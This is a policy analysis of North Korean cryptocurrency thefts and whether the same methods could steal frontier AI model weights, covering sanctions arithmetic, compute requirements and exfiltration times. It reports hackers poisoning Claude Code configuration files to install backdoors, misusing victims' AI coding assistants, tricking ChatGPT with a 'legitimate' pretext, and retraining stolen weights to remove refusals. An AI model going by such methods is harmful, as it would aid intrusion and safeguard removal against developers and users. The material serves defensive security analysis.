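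The Bybit result would change little if companies froze more than Bybit's chief executive reported. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the thieves converted 86.29% of the stolen ether to bitcoin within a month. Even if companies had frozen all the rest, North Korea would have kept $1.26 billion before paying the launderers, compared with $1.40 billion in the table.

For Binance, TRM Labs estimated that the attacker still held roughly $2.4 billion after companies had frozen $2.7 billion. Another $1.3 billion or so was neither frozen nor still held by the attacker, and most of it had probably moved to other addresses or owners. Even if North Korea somehow got nothing for that part, it would still receive between $0.8 billion and $2.3 billion for the $2.4 billion, depending on how much the launderers took.

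### How large the penalty would have to be

For the Bybit theft to lose money, the added penalty would have to be worth at least $170 million, and possibly $1.3 billion. For Binance, the figure is between $850 million and $3.3 billion.

North Korea's legal exports are now too small for another trade ban to quickly cancel the gain from a large theft. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimated them at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and about $330 million in 2023. At the 2023 level, it would take six months to four years of lost exports to cancel the gain from Bybit, and two and a half to ten years to cancel the gain from Binance. The real periods would be longer, because North Korea would also save the cost of making the goods.

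The 2017 export bans were large enough to make even the Binance theft unprofitable on many of these assumptions. By 2018, North Korea's annual exports had fallen by more than $2.5 billion. But the Security Council imposed those bans in response to weapons tests. It can't ban the same exports again, so the argument that sanctions are exhausted is right in this narrow sense.

The thefts are also large compared with North Korea's economy. Monahan put the country's gross domestic product at less than $30 billion, so even if launderers kept two thirds of the Binance money, North Korea's share would equal at least 4% of a year's output.

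A fixed penalty also deters less as thefts grow. Greig cites Chainalysis figures showing that the average reported loss from a suspected North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. A fine or sanction that would have made an average theft unprofitable in 2021 might now cancel only about a quarter of the gain.

The penalties so far are well below these amounts. In November 2026, US authorities seized the infrastructure of FaceStealer, a fake-meeting scheme that had brought in more than $400 million in 18 months, or about $22 million a month. Stopping the scheme for half a year would cost North Korea about $130 million before deducting the launderers' share, less than the smallest penalty that would have cancelled the Bybit gain.

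### The cost of detection and the cost of attribution

The thieves' biggest loss in the Binance theft came from fast detection. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said companies had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Tether and Circle, which issue the two main dollar stablecoins, USDT and USDC, acted two days before the FBI named North Korea, and probably before TRM Labs had published its own accusation.

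The first hour therefore accounts for about 83% of the $2.9 billion. Even if public attribution caused all the later freezes, it led to the freezing of only about 8% of the value stolen. Its effect was probably smaller, since an exchange that receives coins from a notorious theft has good reason to block them whoever the thief is.

Early freezes are partly connected to attribution. The Secret Service and the stablecoin issuers may have suspected North Korea within minutes and acted faster because of it. American companies must also block property that belongs to Lazarus Group, so an official finding can make a voluntary freeze legally required.

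Identification can also raise what launderers charge. A broker who handles North Korean money risks US sanctions, so he may charge more for it. If he would take 5% from an ordinary thief but 12% from North Korea, the difference on the unfrozen Binance money would be about $240 million. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has published what launderers charge different customers for comparable thefts. A broker who works directly with North Koreans also knows who they are without an FBI announcement. He would then be charging extra because his customer is North Korea, and one more public accusation might add little to that charge.

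Detection does not always hurt the thief much either. Bybit discovered its loss in half an hour. Two months later, companies had frozen less than $60 million of the stolen funds, because the hackers had taken mostly ether.

### Kim Yo Jong's denial

North Korea's response to the Binance accusation is the best evidence that being named does the country some harm. On 3 November 2026, state media published a statement in which Kim Yo Jong accused the FBI of trying to brand North Korea a "cyber criminal state". She said the United States wanted to damage its image, dignity and prestige.

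North Korea's foreign ministry had usually answered such accusations. A senior official at South Korea's unification ministry said this was Kim's first statement about hacking, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). The official thought Pyongyang was taking the matter seriously and wanted other countries to see North Korea as a "normal state".

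A more senior spokesperson does suggest more concern, but the statement was very easy to publish and came after the hackers had moved the money. A denial also gives China and Russia an excuse not to close brokers or arrest launderers, so it could protect North Korea's income as well as its prestige. If the leadership worries about its image mainly because a bad one could lead to tougher action, its concern is about the size of P.

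Kim also suggested that the United States had a motive for the theft, citing the Trump administration's plan to keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a strategic reserve. She said that whoever ended up with the recovered money might be behind the hack. The Justice Department later described its forfeiture action as part of an effort to help Binance get its assets back. Even if the government kept some of the money, that would not show who stole it.

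### The possible summit with Trump

North Korea may have had more to lose in diplomacy. Trump had said in August that he wanted to meet Kim Jong Un before the end of the year, and there was speculation about a summit in November. One might have expected a state that valued the meeting to avoid a record theft a few weeks before it.

On 4 November, Kim Yo Jong said she saw "no need" for dialogue with Washington. AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026) reports that she complained about military exercises, demands for denuclearisation and a US report on human trafficking, as well as the theft accusation. North Korea had not answered Trump's offer before the theft, and the week before her statement, a senior South Korean official had said a summit was unlikely for the time being.

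This evidence fits several explanations. The leadership may not have wanted a summit, so the theft put little at risk. It may have wanted one but expected Trump to overlook the theft, and his mild response suggests he was willing to. Kim's refusal could also have been a way to get a better offer. South Korea's unification ministry found the effect on a summit hard to predict.

An earlier case also suggests that diplomacy doesn't stop the thefts. In April 2018 an exchange employee opened malware that led to a $250 million theft. Kim Jong Un met South Korea's president that month and Trump in June. But US officials didn't publicly describe the theft until 2020, so the hackers could reasonably have expected the summits to be over before anyone accused them, which they could not have expected in 2026.

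### Traces, false identities and brokers

North Korean hackers also take trouble to hide, but mostly for reasons other than avoiding identification. The Binance hackers, for example, destroyed their tools as they went, which probably protected their methods for use against other exchanges.

False identities help the hackers reach their victims. In the FaceStealer scheme, according to Greig, they took over real people's accounts and read old chats to write convincing messages to the owners' contacts, sometimes months later. They also used AI to make fake videos of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry. A criminal with no reputation to protect would still need these disguises, because victims wouldn't agree to meet someone they knew was a thief.

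Brokers would be useful to North Korea even if it did not care about hiding its role, because it could not deposit hundreds of millions of dollars at a normal bank under its own name.

An effort to shift the blame would be better evidence of concern about reputation, especially if it cost money or made a theft less likely to succeed. There is one example from the early years. In 2017 BAE Systems found clumsy Russian in malware from a campaign against banks in Poland and other countries, and took it to be a false clue planted by Lazarus Group. The trick took little effort, but it would have been pointless if the hackers did not care at all whom investigators blamed.

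The later thefts suggest the opposite. Money from the Phemex and Bybit thefts passed through the same address two days apart, although creating a new address costs almost nothing. The launderers may have done this by mistake, but their employer evidently had not required them to keep the money from the two thefts separate. The hackers also kept using fake recruiters and infected coding tests after US agencies had publicly linked these methods to North Korea, so they seem to have cared more about whether a method worked than whether it could be traced to them.

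### Guessing at motives from behaviour

No public document shows how North Korea's leaders weigh the consequences of being identified. Kim Jong Un may approve every large theft, or he may set a revenue target and leave the rest to the agency. This matters because hackers' incentives can differ from the state's. Greig reported that, according to the US Treasury, the leader of one group of North Korean IT workers in Russia made sure the workers met their earnings targets. If the hackers have similar targets, they may accept being identified when the country's diplomats would prefer to avoid it.

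North Korea could not have hidden the thefts for long. A company that loses billions of dollars in cryptocurrency will eventually find its wallets empty, and the transfers stay on a public ledger. Even Sky Mavis, which had no proper alarm, noticed after six days. The thieves could avoid detection only by not stealing the money, so their decision to go ahead doesn't show that they chose to be detected, only that they expected the theft to be worth it.

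The Bangladesh Bank heist is a useful comparison because the thieves could hide the loss for a while. They designed their concealment to last only about 33 hours, so even they do not seem to have expected to keep the theft secret permanently.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out any theft in which North Korea hid its role. If its hackers sometimes take more care to hide their role, and succeed, the public cases will make them look less concerned about being identified than they are.

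North Korea has never faced a very large added penalty for a heist, so its behaviour shows only how it responds to weaker ones. A strong penalty, such as China closing the brokers' businesses after a theft, might still deter it.

### Penalties that could still hurt

The formula suggests governments should try to increase f and c, the shares that North Korea loses to freezes and launderers. Action against cashing out could do this. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) argues that most UN members lack the expertise, laws or money to detect the hacking and early laundering, but may be able to act against a broker in their own territory. It lists China, Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates among the countries where brokers and other helpers have worked.

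Arrests and closures would make laundering riskier, so the remaining brokers would probably charge more. If their share of the unfrozen Binance money rose from 12% to 50%, North Korea would lose another $1.3 billion. This is more than the added penalty needed to cancel the gain from that theft, and it would not require a new UN resolution.

Higher laundering fees alone would probably still not make such a large theft unprofitable. With operating costs of $300 million, launderers would have to keep about 91% of the unfrozen Binance money, or 79% of the Bybit money, before North Korea made a loss. Faster freezes would help, but even if companies had frozen 70% of the Binance money and launderers had kept two thirds of the rest, North Korea would still have received about $630 million before operating costs.

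Companies can also make the thefts smaller or harder. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, called for stronger regulation, cybersecurity requirements and more investment in protecting cryptocurrency firms. These measures reduce V and increase O. In *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft*, TRM Labs urges companies to look for patterns of laundering across several blockchains instead of relying on fixed lists of addresses, which would increase f. Both companies sell security or tracing services and would benefit from these changes, but the heists support their advice. A withdrawal limit, for example, would have worked against any thief, whether or not he had been identified.

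The US State Department favours more conventional pressure. A spokesperson told the South Korean news agency Yonhap, in an article carried by The Korea Times, that the department wants coordinated sanctions and "proactive measures" by all UN members to stop North Korea from funding its weapons. Sanctions that only add more North Koreans to existing lists will probably do little. They could do more if they threatened the Chinese banks and brokers that North Korea depends on, because those businesses have other customers and legal income to lose. Lawfare's *The World’s Underground Bankers* describes Chinese underground banks as part of a criminal infrastructure serving many kinds of clients, so some of them might decide that North Korea's business was not worth the risk of sanctions.

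China could impose the most serious penalty. Without Russia's agreement, it could arrest launderers, search for North Korean accounts at its banks or restrict trade. Its leaders would have to be willing, and evidence about who committed a theft might help persuade them. If a theft hurt Chinese companies or embarrassed Beijing, being identified as the thief could therefore harm North Korea much more than it has so far.

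## What stolen AI model weights would be worth to a sanctioned state

North Korea can spend or sell the cryptocurrency it steals, but model weights are harder to turn into money. To profit from them, North Korea would have to run the model, find a buyer or extort money from the developer. For some purposes, a free model would work just as well.

### Coins and weights compared

| | Stolen cryptocurrency | Stolen model weights |
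|---|---|---|
| Does the owner lose the original? | Yes | No, the thief makes a copy |
| Can anyone freeze it or take it back? | Often, if it is a stablecoin or reaches an exchange | No, though police could seize a computer that holds a copy |
| Does it have a market price? | Yes, a public one | No |
| How fast does it lose value? | The price can rise or fall | It probably loses most of its value within months, as newer models come out |
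| What does the thief need to use it? | Launderers and brokers | Advanced chips, and software that can run the model |
| Can the thief sell it twice? | No | Yes, so each buyer will pay less |

A thief who ran a stolen model himself would lose nothing to asset freezes or launderers' fees, and the copy would still work even if the developer changed all its passwords. But the value of what is stolen, V in the earlier formula for a thief's gain, is much harder to estimate for weights than for bitcoin, and it falls whenever a rival developer releases a better model.

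*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long closed models keep their lead over open-weight ones. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. If open-weight developers stay about three months behind, someone who steals the best publicly available closed model on its release day has about three months before a free model matches it.

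An unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and outsiders cannot measure how much earlier.

### What North Korean hackers do with AI

The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2026 report by the South Korean security company Genians on Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Genians spent months studying logs from servers that the group used to control its malware, and found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama had been started at least once, and GPT4All had been set up to search a collection of documents before answering, which would help a spy sort through stolen files.

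The hackers had also collected speech-recognition software, components for building AI agents, and Korean blog posts on how to use such tools. Genians found no training data or newly trained models, and concluded that the group was learning to use existing AI in its attacks. These findings could not be independently verified, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026).

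Some of their questions were quite basic. One hacker wrote a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, translated it with Google and pasted it into ChatGPT. A less capable model could probably have answered it. But TraderTraitor, the group that robbed Bybit and Binance, may be further ahead than Kimsuky.

North Koreans have used American AI services for other deceptions:

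- In 2025, Kimsuky used AI to make a fake South Korean military ID, according to Fortune (2025).
- ChatGPT's rules should have prevented this, but the hackers apparently asked for a sample design for a "legitimate" purpose, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025).
- Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used AI to create false identities and get through technical tests for jobs.

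In November 2026, Google said that a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had broken into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and used the victims' own AI coding assistants to spread malware (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Hackers who can do this can use a commercial model at the victim's expense, without stealing its weights or opening an account.

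### Free models and false accounts

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects its results in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | What the tests covered | How far behind open-weight models were |
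|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability, and North Korea would probably care most about hacking. Stolen weights might therefore stay useful to its hackers for about six months instead of three. The gap in hacking may be shrinking, though, from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

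Even a model six months behind can produce working cyberattacks. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

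Someone with a false account can use the newest closed models, but the developer can see what he asks and ban him. He can then open another account. North Korea's IT workers are used to this kind of deception. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, they hid their nationality to get work on animation projects led by American and Japanese companies, including Amazon.

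Stolen weights would give North Korea the ability of the newest models with the privacy of an open-weight one. It can already get each of these separately and would gain only the combination, so the weights would be worth much less to it than to someone with no other access to AI.

### Hacking without the developer's safeguards

Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A thief who copies only the weights leaves the screening programs behind. The copied model will still tend to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can weaken that tendency with further training.

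Helping its hackers steal more is the most plausible use of a stolen model for North Korea, because it already has thousands of hackers and a profitable way to employ them. The size of the benefit is guesswork. North Korea was stealing roughly $100 million a month in 2026, not counting Binance. If a stolen model raised that by 20% for six months, it would bring in an extra $120 million, before subtracting frozen funds and launderers' fees. That is less than the average attack brought in that year.

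The 20% is invented and could easily be too high, because ordinary AI tools already help with the messages, false identities and coding tests that TraderTraitor uses in its fake job offers. But a better model could help more with finding unknown software flaws or running many break-ins at once. If it enabled one more theft the size of Bybit's, it would be worth about twelve times as much as in the example.

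### Weapons and other research

North Korea has its own AI researchers. A report by INSS, a South Korean state think tank, describes their studies of facial recognition, tracking several moving objects, and imitating voices with limited computing power, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. In November 2026 the country presented its own chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom". Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, reports that the chatbot bans questions about society and politics and warns users that they are "fully responsible" for the consequences.

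None of this shows that North Korea uses language models to design weapons. A stolen frontier model could plausibly help its engineers write simulation software, solve technical problems or read foreign research. It could also answer biology questions that developers normally block, although GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of SaferAI's biology tasks either. A model cannot supply missile fuel, rare materials or flight test results, and North Korea can get practical advice from Russia.

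North Korea might also use a stolen model to improve its own. Its researchers could ask the stolen model many questions and train a smaller one on the answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model would need far fewer chips and would keep what it had learned after the original became outdated. They could do the same with an open-weight model, or more slowly by using false accounts to query an AI company's model.

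### Selling the weights to Russia or China

There is no public evidence that North Korea has offered AI weights to either country. The best argument that it could is its trade with Russia. *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine* (Swanström, Szepanski and Huard, 2026) describes how North Korea has received fuel, food and know-how in return for shells, missiles and soldiers. It could trade weights the same way, without needing a market price or a launderer.

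For general use, the stolen model would still give Russia a lead of about three months over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it could download, and part of that lead would pass while the two sides negotiated. Russia would also want proof that the model was genuine. North Korea could let Russian experts question it on a computer North Korea controlled and compare its answers with those of the public version. Once Russia had the file, North Korea could not take it back if Russia failed to pay. North Korea could also sell copies to other buyers, and Russia could not stop it.

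Chinese AI companies could get more out of the weights than North Korea could, because they have the engineers to study a rival's model and the computing power to use it in training their own. But a company caught with stolen weights would risk American sanctions and lawsuits, and the Chinese government already has capable hackers. North Korea would therefore have something to sell mainly if it had broken into a lab that Chinese hackers had not.

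### Extortion

North Korea leaked stolen files in the Sony Pictures attack and demanded ransoms in the WannaCry attack. If it stole a model's weights, it could threaten to publish them unless the developer paid. A leak would let competitors run the model without paying the developer and let anyone remove its safeguards.

The threat has several weaknesses. The developer could not check that North Korea had deleted its copies, so it would have to rely on North Korea's word. American companies also cannot legally pay North Korea without the government's permission. The largest ransom publicly known by 2024 was $75 million, about 5% of the amount stolen from Bybit, though the leading AI developers could afford far more. A developer that was about to release a better model might also refuse to pay. North Korea is not known to have demanded a ransom over AI weights.

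### The chips needed to run a frontier model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips running it. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The leading closed developers generally do not publish the size of their models, so this example uses Kimi K3, the open-weight model on which K3.1 Pro is based, and assumes a stolen model would be about as large.

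Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, which gives:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is a little bigger, because some parts use more than 4 bits. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, reports a measured size of 1,561 gigabytes. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

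The chips also need some memory for the conversation itself. These are some of the Nvidia set-ups that people have considered for K3:

| Chips | Total memory | Can they run Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No, they fall about 25 GB short |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100 | About 2,720 GB | Yes |

The totals for the B200 and B300 come from Spheron, another cloud company. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a server with eight B300s. The project's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists a set-up with two H200 servers.

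If a stolen model stored each parameter in 8 bits, it would need at least 2.8 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the 32 H100s provide. The thief could compress it to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality.

North Korea could easily afford the chips. Hyperstack rented its 32 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if the price held. For better performance, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts their cost at about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million). That is about half a percent of the lowest estimate of what North Korea kept from the Bybit theft. The chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, which is manageable even in a country short of electricity.

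Hyperstack's set-up could handle at most 49 requests at once, enough for a team of hackers but not for North Korea's whole cyber force. North Korea would need hundreds or thousands of chips to give many people fast answers, and far more to train a new frontier model.

The thief also needs software that can run the model. vLLM's engineers had to write new code for K3's unusual design, and they could work from Moonshot's published technical details. Someone who stole a closed model's weights without its code would have to work out the design without such details, which could use up much of the lead gained from the theft.

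Buying access is much simpler. vLLM's set-up can give one user about 118 tokens a second, or roughly 10 million a day. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so that much output would cost about $100 a day, plus a charge for input tokens.

### North Korea's access to computing

North Korea cannot legally buy advanced chips, and little is known about how many it has. INSS reported that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia gaming graphics cards. A Particle News summary of the report calls the card the "RTX 2700", which does not exist. If INSS meant the RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory, North Korea would need nearly 200 of them just to hold Kimi K3, and the links between the cards would make the model run very slowly.

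North Korea may have obtained better equipment since then. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reported in January that the country was bringing in these computers and GPUs for hacking and AI development. Even if Daily NK's sources are right, a high-end gaming computer is far less powerful than a server with eight B300s.

China has far more suitable chips, including some that the United States has tried to keep out. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes continued deliveries to a Chinese research facility. Leong's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (2026) reports that procurement records show restricted H200s reaching a university with close ties to military research. If Chinese buyers can get around the controls, a broker working for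 North Korea might too. But North Korean hackers living in China would need someone to give them access to these particular machines, and there is no public evidence that anyone has.

Renting computing power may be the easiest option. A 2024 study published by 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center think tank, warned that North Korea could rent cloud computing through shell companies, according to DatacenterDynamics. The study did not accuse any provider of having such a customer. North Korea already uses false identities and front companies for other business, so this seems well within its ability. But a provider could cut off the service or give the police the machines holding the stolen weights.

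Therefore, North Korea could probably run one copy of a stolen frontier model, most likely on computers outside the country. Whether it has ever run any model of this size is unknown.

### Russia, Iran and China

Like North Korea, Russia has already lost much of its trade with the West, so stealing weights might bring few new sanctions. But it still earns a great deal from legal exports and may hope for relief from existing sanctions, so it would risk more than North Korea. Russia also has a strong record of stealing information from technology companies. In 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had read its executives' emails and accessed some of its source code. Russia could probably do more with stolen weights than North Korea, because it has better engineers and has AI companies that could adapt the model, though export controls limit those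 companies' supply of chips.

Iran's isolation is closer to North Korea's. UN sanctions on it returned in September 2025, and most of its oil exports have gone to China in recent years. In 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of data, about 20 times the size of Kimi K3's weights, from universities around the world, partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The defendants allegedly sold some of it through Iranian websites. The case shows that a sanctioned state may want research as well as money. Iran would have many of the same difficulties as North Korea in getting chips, and it could fall back on the same free models.

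China could make the best use of stolen weights. It has many chips despite American export controls, and companies such as Moonshot have engineers who already build models close to the frontier. Those engineers would probably learn more from an unreleased model than from a public one, which they can already query through accounts.

China also has the most to lose. It trades with the countries where the leading closed developers are based, and its technology companies depend on foreign customers and equipment. It has responded to the threat of sanctions before. In September 2015, when the United States was considering them over Chinese hacking, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies afterwards, although US officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

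Chinese hackers would therefore have good reason to keep a theft of weights secret for years. North Korea would have less reason to worry about being named, but it would also want the theft to stay hidden while it was using the model. If the developer found out, it could fix the weakness that let the hackers in, and they would lose their chance to steal its next model.

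## Whether the heist methods would work against an AI developer

North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). But its hackers have broken into companies with the same kinds of staff, suppliers and software tools as AI developers, and in 2026 malware that Google attributed to them reached OpenAI. Their methods could probably get them into an AI developer's network. They would then have to copy out a file of a terabyte or more, which cryptocurrency thieves don't have to do.

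### Deceived employees and false hires

The intrusions at Safe and Binance, and probably the one at Sky Mavis, began when an engineer downloaded something that looked like work or a job offer. AI developers share this weakness, because their engineers hear from recruiters so often that a stranger with a job offer does not stand out, and they run other people's code as part of their work. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a likely North Korean group that was still using infected coding tests in June 2026, and such tests would work just as well on engineers at an AI company.

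For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how attackers might steal an AI developer's research ideas. The experts thought even amateurs could succeed with social engineering, because it depends more on mistakes by the victim's staff than on the attacker's skill. Ideas are easier to steal than weights, since an employee can reveal one in conversation. But a thief who wanted either would often start by taking over an employee's account or computer.

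Hackers can also keep trying. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, and one more succeeded. If an AI developer stops 98% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69%.

The damage then depends on what the employee's computer can reach. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though he expected developers to stop allowing this. One infected coding test could be enough to steal weights stored on the laptop, but the hackers would still have most of their work to do if the weights were only in a data centre.

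North Korea also gets its own people hired. In June 2025, US prosecutors described a scheme in which North Korean IT workers got remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Someone involved used this access in early 2024 to reach files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Also in 2025, Okta, a company that manages logins, reported that suspected North Korean applicants had been seeking more interviews at AI companies since mid-2023.

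The contractor didn't make frontier models, and most of these workers seem to want salaries. A new remote employee would also be unlikely to get access to the weights of a leading model. He could still learn who has access, as the Binance hackers did from their first break-in.

### Suppliers

The Bybit thieves altered the approval page at Bybit's supplier, Safe, so they never had to break into Bybit itself. AI developers depend on many more outsiders, including cloud companies that run their models and volunteers who write free software. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them.

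The clearest public example involving a leading AI developer began with an attack on Axios, a free software component used in a huge number of web programs. On 31 March 2026, hackers released malicious versions of Axios after tricking its maintainer into installing malware during a fake online meeting. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. In April, OpenAI disclosed that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded one of the malicious versions. The company found no evidence that the hackers had taken user data or altered its software, but it replaced the signing certificate as a precaution.

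The poisoned versions went to anyone who installed Axios that night, so the hackers probably did not choose OpenAI specifically. The wide distribution made the attack easy to notice, and the versions were withdrawn within hours. An attack on an AI developer through a supplier would be more dangerous if the malicious code activated only for that developer, as the code planted at Safe did for Bybit.

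North Korean hackers continued to poison free software after the Axios attack. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in such attacks.

### Permissions and AI coding tools

At Ronin, the hackers used a permission that nobody had cancelled, and at Binance they used one engineer's permission to deploy software. An AI developer grants many similar permissions, and its coding assistants may hold some of them.

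KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026), a German article about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that hackers from the suspected North Korean group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE posed as recruiters, got into companies' internal code and changed the settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. When employees opened the code with the assistant, it downloaded a backdoor onto their computers.

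Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) warns that any organisation that keeps its coding assistants' settings in shared code is exposed to the same trick, not only cryptocurrency companies. AI developers are among the heaviest users of these tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an assistant with broad access to a developer's code might show confidential material to staff not permitted to see it.

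AI developers have one advantage over an exchange. A hot wallet exists to send assets to outsiders, so the Binance hackers' orders looked like ordinary withdrawals. An AI company's customers need only the answers a closed model produces, not a copy of its weights. The company's servers should therefore never send the weights out, and it can design its systems to prevent that.

However, the weights of a popular model cannot stay offline like the keys to a cold wallet, because servers, often in several data centres at once, have to keep them in memory to answer customers.

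### Long dwell time

The hackers spent about a year inside Bangladesh Bank, 17 days inside Safe and four to eight weeks inside Binance before each theft, learning how the victim's systems worked. Intruders at an AI developer would need to do the same, since outsiders do not know where the developer keeps its weights or what protects them.

There is little public evidence about how quickly an AI developer would detect intruders. ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) that it had not noticed earlier. This is weak evidence because it involved a failed safeguard rather than an intrusion, but it suggests that a well-funded developer can overlook a problem for about as long as Bangladesh Bank did.

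### How long it takes to copy the weights

The Binance hackers took most of the $6.3 billion in about 20 minutes, because moving a billion dollars of cryptocurrency takes no more data than moving one dollar. But copying model weights takes longer when the file is larger or the connection is slower.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), somewhat more than those of Kimi K3. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief would need about 4.4 hours to transfer them.

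| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Large data centres often have connections faster than 10 gigabits per second, so without a limit on outgoing data, copying the weights could be about as quick as robbing Binance. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than 1,300 times as long.

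This gives the developer time to react. The next table assumes that the developer takes as long to stop the copying as the heist victims took to notice the theft or, in Binance's case, to stop it.

| Response time | Copied at 1 gigabit per second | Copied at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour (Bybit) | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 hours 51 minutes (Binance) | 87% | 0.9% |
| About 40 hours (Bangladesh Bank) | All of it | 9% |
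| Six days (Ronin) | All of it | 32% |

At the slower speed, the thief would have less than a third of the file even if the developer took as long to respond as Sky Mavis did. An incomplete copy is usually of little use, whereas an interrupted cryptocurrency thief keeps whatever he has already moved. These response times may be too optimistic, though, because copying weights, unlike emptying a wallet, leaves nothing missing for the developer to notice.

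### RAND's five attackers

Most discussions of weight security use a framework from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by what they can put into a single operation.

| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
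|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates; also employees who abuse their access |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
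| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

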